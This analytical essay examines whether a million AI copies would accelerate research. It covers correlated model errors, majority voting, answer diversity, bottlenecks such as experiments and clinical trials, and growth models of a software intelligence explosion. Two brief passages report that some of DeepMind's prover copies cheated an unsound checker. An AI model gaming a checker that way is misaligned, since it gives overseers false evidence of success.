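Copies don't have to communicate for their errors to be correlated. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly but only a 20% chance with a trick question, and one question in five is a trick. A single copy is right 76% of the time. If a million copies vote on questions with two possible answers, the majority gets every ordinary question right and every trick question wrong, for a score of 80%. A million voters with 76% accuracy and independent errors would score practically 100%. The correlation between the copies' errors, ρ, is 0.43 here because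 they all tend to get the same questions wrong.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found this pattern in 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The most common answer was right for 45% of problems, and this figure stopped improving after about 64 attempts. Yet for 88% of problems, at least one of the 256 attempts was right. Voting helped because wrong answers were often scattered, so the right one could win with well under half the votes. But if the answer the model gives most often is wrong, adding copies only makes the vote more likely to pick it.

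### Do models from different developers err together?

Polling models from several developers does not necessarily avoid shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those.

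Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison unfairly favors people, because the annotators' majority defines the right answer, so most of them can't be wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when from different developers. This is a bad sign for expert-level copies, though the similarity may partly reflect the questions, since the few that strong models miss are probably the most misleading.

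Polling several models can be less accurate than asking the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

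*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions about real events. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 forecasters. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those come from a different study. Some of the correlation would remain even among good forecasters who never shared a source, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster.

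### When a computer can check the answer

Shared mistakes matter much less if a computer can test each answer, as it can for a formal proof or a program with a good set of tests. One right copy is then enough, and the others' mistakes only waste computing power. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

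For an idea that comes up once in a million tries, a thousand copies have a 0.1% chance of finding it, a million have a 63% chance, and three million have a 95% chance. This may be the best argument for running a million copies. An idea too rare for any one researcher to count on becomes more likely than not. (The checker has to be sound, of course, as DeepMind found with its hundred provers.)

If the model can never produce the idea, *p* is zero and no number of copies will help. An average success rate can hide this. Suppose a model has a one-in-100,000 chance per try on a tenth of the problems in a set and no chance on the rest. Its average chance is one in a million, so the formula predicts that a million tries at each problem will solve 63% of the set, but they will solve only 10%. Bay and Yearick prove that using the average always overestimates the share of problems solved when some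 are harder than others.

Repeated sampling looked very powerful in early experiments. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 models attempt mathematics problems 10,000 times each. According to Bay and Yearick's analysis of the logs from those attempts, the smaller model solved 27% of a set of competition problems on an average attempt, but 98% at least once.

Results were less encouraging on harder problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very difficult mathematics problems. One run solved 29%, and two runs together solved 35%. Doubling the number of runs repeatedly, up to 32, raised the total to 39%, 43%, 45% and then 46%. Epoch AI then tried ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each and solved none of them.

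Those extra tries are good evidence about thousands of copies but not about a million. If each of the ten problems had a one-in-1,000 chance of being solved per try, the 1,000 tries would have had a 63% chance of at least one solution. At one in a million, the chance would have been only 0.1%, so the experiment can't distinguish a very small chance of success from none. Other experiments have the same limitation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, couldn't measure success rates below about one in 10,000.

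The pattern seems similar for scientific hypotheses. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) tested how often models could reach the hypotheses of published papers by sampling. On average, attempts succeeded reasonably often, but mostly on the easier papers, and the models could not reach the hypotheses of many others in any practical number of tries.

Runs of other models added little to GPT-5's total. Together, all the runs Epoch AI had collected, using models from several developers, solved 57% of the problems. The largest addition came from ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model had, probably because it was the only one that could search the web. Adding a new tool therefore seems to have helped more than adding models from other developers.

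One run of a better model can solve more problems than many runs of older ones. Before GPT-5.2 Pro attempted the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, all earlier models together had solved 13 of them. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in a single run, including four that no earlier model had solved, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. But extra runs of the same model can also solve new problems. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, ten more runs of GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the tier between them, and one of them solved a problem that no model had solved before.

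### Do copies have the same ideas?

Many research tasks have no answer key, so it also matters how varied the copies' suggestions are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. A program rated the similarity of each pair of answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same. For 79% of the model-request combinations, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. In the best-known example, nearly every metaphor for time seemed to be a river or a weaver.

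Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is bound to be low. Schaeffer and colleagues looked instead at answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas, and found that 20 to 32% of such pairs also exceed 0.8. The original answers exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. There was also no human comparison in the original study. (Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did include people, and found models' answers to creative tasks much more alike than people's.)

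In the critics' own data, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models still used a river, but others used pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Uncommon answers like these matter more when there are many copies. If one suggestion in 200 is unusual, a million copies making one suggestion each will produce about 5,000 unusual ones, and the difficulty is recognising which are good.

Discussion can further reduce the variety of answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered questions and then revised their answers twice. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that saw only their own earlier answers ended up with the equivalent of about six different answers, compared with 1.8 when they saw each other's. Accuracy rose from 10% to between 26 and 28% in both cases,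 so the improvement came from revising rather than from seeing other copies' answers.

Agreement is a problem only when the shared answer is wrong, and more accurate copies agree more. But these teams were wrong nearly three times in four, so much of their agreement must have been on wrong answers.

### Can diversity beat ability?

The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual solvers. In their simulation, solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a ring. Each solver checks three fixed distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher number, and stops when none of the three steps helps. In a group, another solver then continues from that point. Ten solvers chosen at random typically did better than the ten best, because the best ones took similar steps and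 got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that assumes no solver always finds the best answer, but somebody in the pool can improve on any answer short of the best. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group always reaches the best answer. The top performers from a very large population are all clones of the single best solver, so as a group they get stuck wherever that solver does.

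The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the assumptions practically guarantee this conclusion. The theorem assumes that somebody can always improve on the random group's answer, so that group can't fail, while the "best" group has no more ideas than one person. She also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity, which the philosopher Daniel Singer later disputed. But a team led by Patrick Grim, which included Singer, found that the result depends on the numbers in the ring being random. If neighbouring numbers are similar, so that a method that works in one place tends to work elsewhere, the best performers can win.

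Thompson's point about clones is damaging if the theorem is meant to describe human teams, since nobody hires ten identical experts. A company that runs a million copies of its best model comes much closer to doing so. The assumption that some solver can always improve on the current answer is harder to defend for AI. In October 2025, 43% of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems remained unsolved by every model it had tested. The theorem also assumes that every solver recognises a better answer, which limits it to problems where answers are easy to check.

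Trammell argues more intuitively that shared biases would hold back copies of Claude Fable 5 even if each were as clever as Einstein. He suggests that Einstein and the physicist Niels Bohr together could have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. Einstein never accepted the theory as complete, and Bohr defended it. A hundred Einsteins would have had the same objections, and perhaps nobody to answer them. This is only a thought experiment, but it describes a problem that voting formulas leave out. Besides repeating each other's errors, identical researchers may all decline to work on the idea that turns out to be right.

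*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that developers should build communities of different models instead of one supreme model. Singer and Garzino Demo expect such a community to try more hypotheses and to pursue unpopular ones for longer, as scientific communities sometimes do. Some members could also take risks while others stay cautious, and it is hard for one researcher to do both. They add that AI models could work this way without the friction that makes varied human teams difficult to run.

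Much of Singer and Garzino Demo's evidence comes from human science and from abstract models like Hong and Page's. The studies of correlated errors suggest that buying models from several companies adds little variety, but they ask for more variety than that, including models with different architectures and training data. Kohli's nine judges were all large language models of the same general kind, so his results don't rule out larger gains from models that work in very different ways.

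Bertalanič and Fortuna found a modest gain from mixing three families of small models. A debating team could be worth only a limited number of different answers, however large it grew. Mixing raised that limit from about 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems, and from about 1.2 to between 1.8 and 1.9 on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

### How could a developer make copies differ?

The easiest way to make copies' answers differ is to add randomness. A model chooses each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues already used ordinary randomness, and the answers were still very similar. More deliberate methods may do better. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's attempts away from each other as it generates them. In one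 test with ten attempts per problem, this method solved 54% of the school mathematics problems that ordinary sampling had never solved. A second batch of ordinary attempts would probably have solved some of them too.

Developers can also give copies different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues report that prompting reliably increases the measured variety of answers. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model classified speakers at council meetings from three different kinds of input. Between 24 and 30% of each version's errors were unique to it, and a majority vote of the three was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single version. DeepMind's hundred provers were copies of one model with different personas and experiences, and they split into cheats, whistleblowers and honest solvers.

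Prompts don't always help, though. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study of AI-generated code in which neither new prompts nor higher temperatures fixed the lack of variety. Singer and Garzino Demo also doubt that a model can play its own devil's advocate. If its training data left out a particular chemical interaction, a copy told to criticise will usually miss it too.

Different memories and further training could make copies differ more. Copies that have spent months on different projects would have different notes, and a developer could train some of them on different material. Trammell hopes this will make AI teams more varied, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains, but he cites no experiment.

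Further training slows the copies down, because copies on the same hardware can no longer all use one set of weights. But a developer wouldn't need a million variants. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.4 between copies of the same variant and 0.1 between copies of different variants. A million copies of one variant are then worth 2.5 independent opinions. Spread evenly over ten variants, they are worth 7.7, and over a hundred, 9.7. Beyond ten variants, the developer would gain more by making the variants less alike than by adding new ones.

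## What stays slow when thinking is plentiful?

Even if copies avoided duplicating each other's work and repeating each other's mistakes, they would still face delays, because most research involves more than thinking. Biologists wait for cells to grow, and AI researchers wait for training runs to finish. A copy that thinks a million times faster than a person would have to wait just as long for the same cells or training run.

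### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run one step at a time. If a fraction *s* of a job's time is fixed and the rest of the job goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times faster. Suppose a tenth of the time is fixed. Making the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole job 5.3-fold, and making it a hundred times faster speeds it up 9.2-fold. After a million-fold speed-up of the rest, the whole job is still slightly less than ten times faster. For the whole job to go a thousand times faster, the fixed part would have to be less than a thousandth of the original time.

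Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how little of a project's time can go to thinking. The company settled on the design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Instant design would have saved only a few days out of eleven months, though the design was that quick only because of decades of earlier research.

### Amodei's five limits

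Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the last result.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems such as the weather soon become unpredictable.
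- **Human constraints.** Laws, safety rules and people's habits slow down many changes that are technically possible.
- **Physical law.** Signals can't travel faster than light, for example, and computation needs some minimum of energy.

Amodei points out that intelligence can loosen some of these limits over time, for example by designing a larger accelerator or a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, the same tenfold speed-up would result if thinking became instant and a tenth of the work stayed as slow as it is now.

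### A clinical trial with unlimited thinking

Suppose a company tests a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, in patients who would otherwise have a 2% risk each year. By a standard statistical formula, the company needs to observe about 840 heart attacks to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. With 10,000 patients, half of them on a placebo, this takes about 56 months. The other times in the first column are round numbers made up for this example.

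| Step (months) | Today | Thinking takes no time | Administration also takes half as long | The drug also works better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the trial | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get approvals and sign up hospitals | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Recruit patients | 18 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Treat and follow patients | 56 | 56 | 56 | 7 |
| Analyse the results | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
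| **Total** | **102** | **92** | **74** | **25** |

Instant thinking makes the trial only 1.1 times as fast. If AI also halves the time for approvals, recruitment and review, the trial is 1.4 times as fast. In the last column, better research has produced a drug that halves the risk instead of cutting it by a fifth. The company then needs to record only about 88 heart attacks, which happen within seven months, and the trial is four times as fast.

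Most of the gain therefore comes from having a better drug to test. Amodei similarly attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. Pfizer and BioNTech's 2020 vaccine trial, which had about 44,000 participants, produced an answer in under four months. It needed only 170 cases of Covid-19 because 162 of those cases were in the placebo group. But finding a better drug may itself require slow experiments. A seven-month trial would also miss any side effect that takes two years to appear.

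### When one input can partly replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps stay as they are. In practice, a laboratory can often use more of one input to make up for less of another, as when a researcher thinks harder about an experiment and then needs fewer of them. Economists often describe this with the formula

*Y* = (*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of research, *L* is the amount of thinking, *K* is another input such as computing power for experiments, and *a* is the weight on thinking. ρ (rho) determines how well the inputs replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which the laboratory changes the ratio of the inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If ρ is below zero, the elasticity is below 1, and no amount of thinking can raise the pace of research above a fixed ceiling.

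The table gives the speed-up from extra thinking if both inputs have equal weight and the amount of computing power stays the same.

| ρ | Elasticity | 900 times the thinking | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

A small change in ρ greatly changes the ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 as an example and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software improve only about 30 times as fast. It also quotes Epoch AI's warning that nobody seems to have a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

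### Jones's model of research tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to a whole range of research tasks. (He is not the Charles Jones who published the growth equation.) The pace of progress in his model is proportional to

(average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

where *r* is the output of each task and θ (theta) plays the role of ρ. If θ is −1, this is the harmonic mean, which the smallest values dominate. With two equally important tasks that both have an output of 1, the mean is 1. If the output of one becomes infinite, the mean rises only to 2.

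Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending, and wages for the rest. Jones calculates what would happen with θ = −1 if machines became infinitely productive:

- If machines get better only at the tasks they already do, progress is 2.25 times as fast.
- If half of those tasks depend on things AI can't improve, such as telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, progress is 1.44 times as fast.
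- If machines get better at all their present tasks and also take over a quarter of the tasks people do now, progress is 4 times as fast.
- If they take over 90% of people's tasks, progress is 225 times as fast.

These multiples are larger than Amdahl's law alone would give because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining work. In the first case, a third of the work becomes instant, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and spending the savings on the other two thirds gives another factor of 1.5. In the last case, a fifteenth of the work remains, so both factors are 15. The second factor requires enough people who can do the remaining tasks at today's wages. Money can't shorten a fixed wait, such as a two-year follow-up, so fields with many such waits would gain less than Jones's figures suggest.

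In the model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With θ = −1, a tenfold speed-up in progress requires AI to take over about half of people's research tasks, however good it is at them. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80%, ten times would be enough. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not achieve a tenfold speed-up in any field where computers can't do more than half of those tasks. He expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software than in drug development or particle physics.

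The evidence for θ = −1 is suggestive at best. In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. But their estimates come from comparing teams of different people, and better machines may have a different effect. Jones also argues from experience that his computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor.

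Even the smallest of his multiples would matter a lot in the long run. If productivity grew 1.44 times as fast, at 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would rise nearly 50-fold in 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

### What five AI researchers expected

AI research depends on chips rather than on patients or cell cultures. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The copies would run on their own chips, and computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

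| Researcher | Shorter period | Longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 (1.5 times as fast) | 30 years in 10 (3 times) |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 (3.3 times) | |
| 3 | | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 (10 times) | 10 years in 3 to 4 (2.5 to 3.3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 (3 times) | 10 years in 1 to 2 (5 to 10 times) |

Forethought summarises the interviewees' answers as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. With λ = 0.75, 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make progress about 385 times as fast if experiments kept up. Most interviewees said the main reason progress would be slower is the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

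The five researchers disagree on whether the speed-up would grow or fade. One thought that once the easy improvements to algorithms had run out, further work on them would yield less and less without more computing power. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to open up new areas for exploratory work that needs little computing power.

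We can also infer very little from these answers about a million-fold increase. In the formula with equal weights, a speed-up of 2 from 900 times the labour implies that ρ is about −1, and a speed-up of 20 implies that it is about −0.07. The corresponding ceilings on the speed-up are 2 and roughly 20,000. Forethought also warns that it found the five through its own professional networks and that they probably represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. None of the five had worked with the coding agents of 2026.

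### OpenAI's tokens and experiments

More recent figures come from inside OpenAI. According to Naam, tokens per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship between the two were a power law, the exponent would be about 0.1.

The two numbers are less comparable than they look. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts experiments per "active experimenter", a figure that in August 2026 reached its highest level since January 2025. The paper uses "researcher" for anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives the 124-fold increase as the change for the typical research employee since December. That employee had barely used agents at the start of the year, so even moderate use would have been a huge increase.

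Working time may be a better measure of how much labour the agents added. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If they had done almost nothing before, total working time rose about fourfold, and the exponent would be about a third instead of a tenth. But an hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, and some of the extra experiments may be due to OpenAI's extra chips. The count of experiments also gives one that settles an important question the same weight as one researchers learn nothing from.

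OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Its report contains some evidence that researchers could have used more chips than they had. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity in the same week.

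People are still a bottleneck too. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents completed only 86% without human help. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that the agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% from March to October. By type of work, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. If agents keep taking the easier tasks, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks agents can't do.

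The November report also has some evidence that labour can replace computing power. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Their answers suggest that a team with agents and 70% of its computing power would get at least as much done as a team with all its computing power and no agents. But this was a survey, and nobody has reported an experiment that tested it by reducing a team's computing power.

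### Getting more from each experiment

If experiments are scarce, copies can spend more time deciding which ones to run. No one has yet measured how much this would help, and the researchers Forethought interviewed gave very different estimates. Some expected better-designed experiments to speed up the experimental part of a project by 10 to 15%, and others by a factor of two to five. Those who gave the low estimates thought that competent researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another researcher suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value. If 1% of experiments produced half of it, a company that could pick them in advance would get 50 times as much value from each unit of computing power.

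Small-scale tests have a better record, because AI companies already use them routinely. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, needs only a hundredth of the computation. Small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, which plentiful AI labour could almost eliminate. Even so, the interviewees' estimates of the speed-up ranged from 5% to tenfold, since some methods work only in large models. One interviewee thought training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

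Copies can also free up chips by making software more efficient. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, so the same budget serves a quarter more requests. OpenAI reported this figure itself, and the saving is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour, but it comes from a production system.

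Simulation works best where people know the rules exactly. In games and formal mathematics, as Naam notes, machines can generate as much training data as needed and check the results without waiting for the physical world. Biology is harder to simulate. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take long laboratory work, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had already determined. Jones cites it as a radical improvement in one task that hasn't by itself sped up drug design much. A simulated patient accurate enough to replace a clinical trial would require data on how drugs affect real patients, which may not exist for a new kind of drug.

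Perhaps the largest gains would come from redesigning the process. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that the best use of abundant thinking might be to build laboratories that return physical results much faster, possibly with designs unlike those made for human staff. Such laboratories could also raise Trammell's ceiling on useful research effort. The Covid-19 vaccines are evidence that redesign can work, even without AI. Companies overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But this was an unusually well-funded emergency effort, and testing still took most of the eleven months. Faster laboratories also have to be built first, and construction is one of the slow steps.

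## Would the copies speed up the making of better AI?

Copies that work on AI software can improve the software that runs them. If they halve the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the larger population can look for the next improvement. This software feedback loop needs no new factories, so it could run much faster than one that depends on better chips.

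A feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier. It saved time for the Xerox engineers designing the next photocopier, but the gain was tiny and the loop died out almost at once.

### When does the loop accelerate?

The growth equation for knowledge gives the condition. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort, software improves at the rate δ × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β), with λ for the returns to parallel work and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort from the same chips. Then *E* = *kA*, where *k* is the effort the chips supply at the start, when *A* is 1. If we substitute this, the growth rate becomes

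δ × *k*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of *A* adds enough effort to multiply the growth rate by 2^λ, but problems also get harder, which divides it by 2^β. If λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.19. If β is 1 instead, each doubling multiplies it by 0.84.

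The number of copies affects only *k*. More copies make the loop start at a higher speed, but they don't affect whether it then speeds up or slows down.

Even a loop that slows down can achieve a lot if it starts with enough copies. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so *r* is only 0.5, and the copies supply 1,000 times the effort of the present staff. Growth starts 32 times as fast as before and then declines, but it doesn't fall back to the old pace until software is 1,000 times better. If software had been doubling every 4.5 months, this would take about 13 months instead of nearly four years. (A ceiling on parallel work of the kind Trammell proposes would reduce the gain.)

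### More researchers or better ones?

The equation treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The paper therefore splits research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks, so it determines how many researchers the copies are equivalent to. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and tasks can only partly replace each other (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.61).

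The table applies the paper's formula to a company with a fixed human staff. It gives total research effort as a multiple of what the staff could supply alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10 times the staff | AI labour worth 1,000 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 134,000 |

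When AI can do half the tasks, going from ten copies per person to a thousand adds little to research effort, because people still have to do the other half. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same increase raises research effort about 19-fold. But with only ten copies per person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because there isn't enough AI labour to spread over the extra tasks.

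The condition for lasting acceleration therefore has two parts. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Acceleration then requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

If only the efficiency condition holds, the number of copies grows quickly, but the tasks that still require humans eventually limit progress. With only the capability condition, AI can do nearly everything, but its workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

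Each condition requires a ratio to exceed 1. For efficiency, the paper divides the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of research staff. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year and staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the ratio is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and it is also harder to measure. The paper combines four estimates, which range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. With the lowest estimate, the loop would soon stop, and with the highest, the efficiency ratio would be about 1.4.

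The paper draws all the uncertain inputs at random many times, and both conditions hold in 49% of the draws. This result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If AI becomes better than any human at a task, such as choosing research directions, the model counts this only as more output on that task, so it could miss an acceleration from superhuman judgement.

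### What the other models assume

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all AI research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden ask the same question in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, from the same year. Both studies treat researchers as interchangeable. According to the comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4, while Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of these values imply acceleration, but the lower end of Davidson and Houlden's range implies that the loop would quickly run down.

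MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that the software loop would accelerate, but their best-known forecast, a century of technological progress in a decade, doesn't depend on that acceleration. They ask what would happen to technology as a whole if AI's research effort matched that of all human researchers and then kept growing. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In their conservative scenario, which has no software loop and no further growth in training runs, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten million-fold in total.

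With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, they calculate that this decade would bring more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. Solving their equation in continuous time gives about 280 years, which is close to their result. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would need only about a 600-fold increase in research effort.

The result depends on λ, which historical data barely constrain. If the ratio of λ to β stays the same, so that the model fits past growth equally well, the decade brings about 220 years of progress when λ is 0.5 and about 58 when λ is 0.2.

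MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider logarithmic returns to research effort. The ten million-fold increase then raises growth to 19.6% a year, somewhat more than the 15% they need for a century of progress in a decade. But this calculation leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and they concede that once they include it, the case "no longer seems clear". Their forecast is therefore fairly robust if each doubling of researchers keeps multiplying the pace of progress by a decent amount, but weak otherwise.

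For AI research alone, Chan and colleagues assume full automation and no bottlenecks in computing power or data. They take their parameters from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three subfields, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality would make growth 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the current doubling time for training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

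Naam's figure of 2.6 for the effect of doubling research labour in this model is correct, since λ is 1.40 and 2^1.40 is 2.64. A λ that high is an odd assumption for a model whose listed frictions include duplicated effort.

A λ of 1.40 can't hold for a large jump in the number of researchers. If the number rose a thousandfold, progress would be nearly 16,000 times as fast, and software would double in quality in about 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues avoid this result because their calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial jump. They also warn that such equations may fail for extremely large amounts of labour.

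With a more ordinary λ, their forecast still shows acceleration, but it is slower. If we halve both parameters, *r* stays at about 1.4, but reaching ten times today's pace takes about 32 months instead of 17. Adding the initial jump would shorten this a great deal. With λ = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 126 times as fast from the first day, if research could use them all. Naam's objection therefore weakens the 17-month estimate more than the case for acceleration.

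The value of *r* is uncertain, and the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields include values below 1. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers during the period studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from extra chips, which would make the true *r* lower than estimated. The estimates also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true *r* could be higher.

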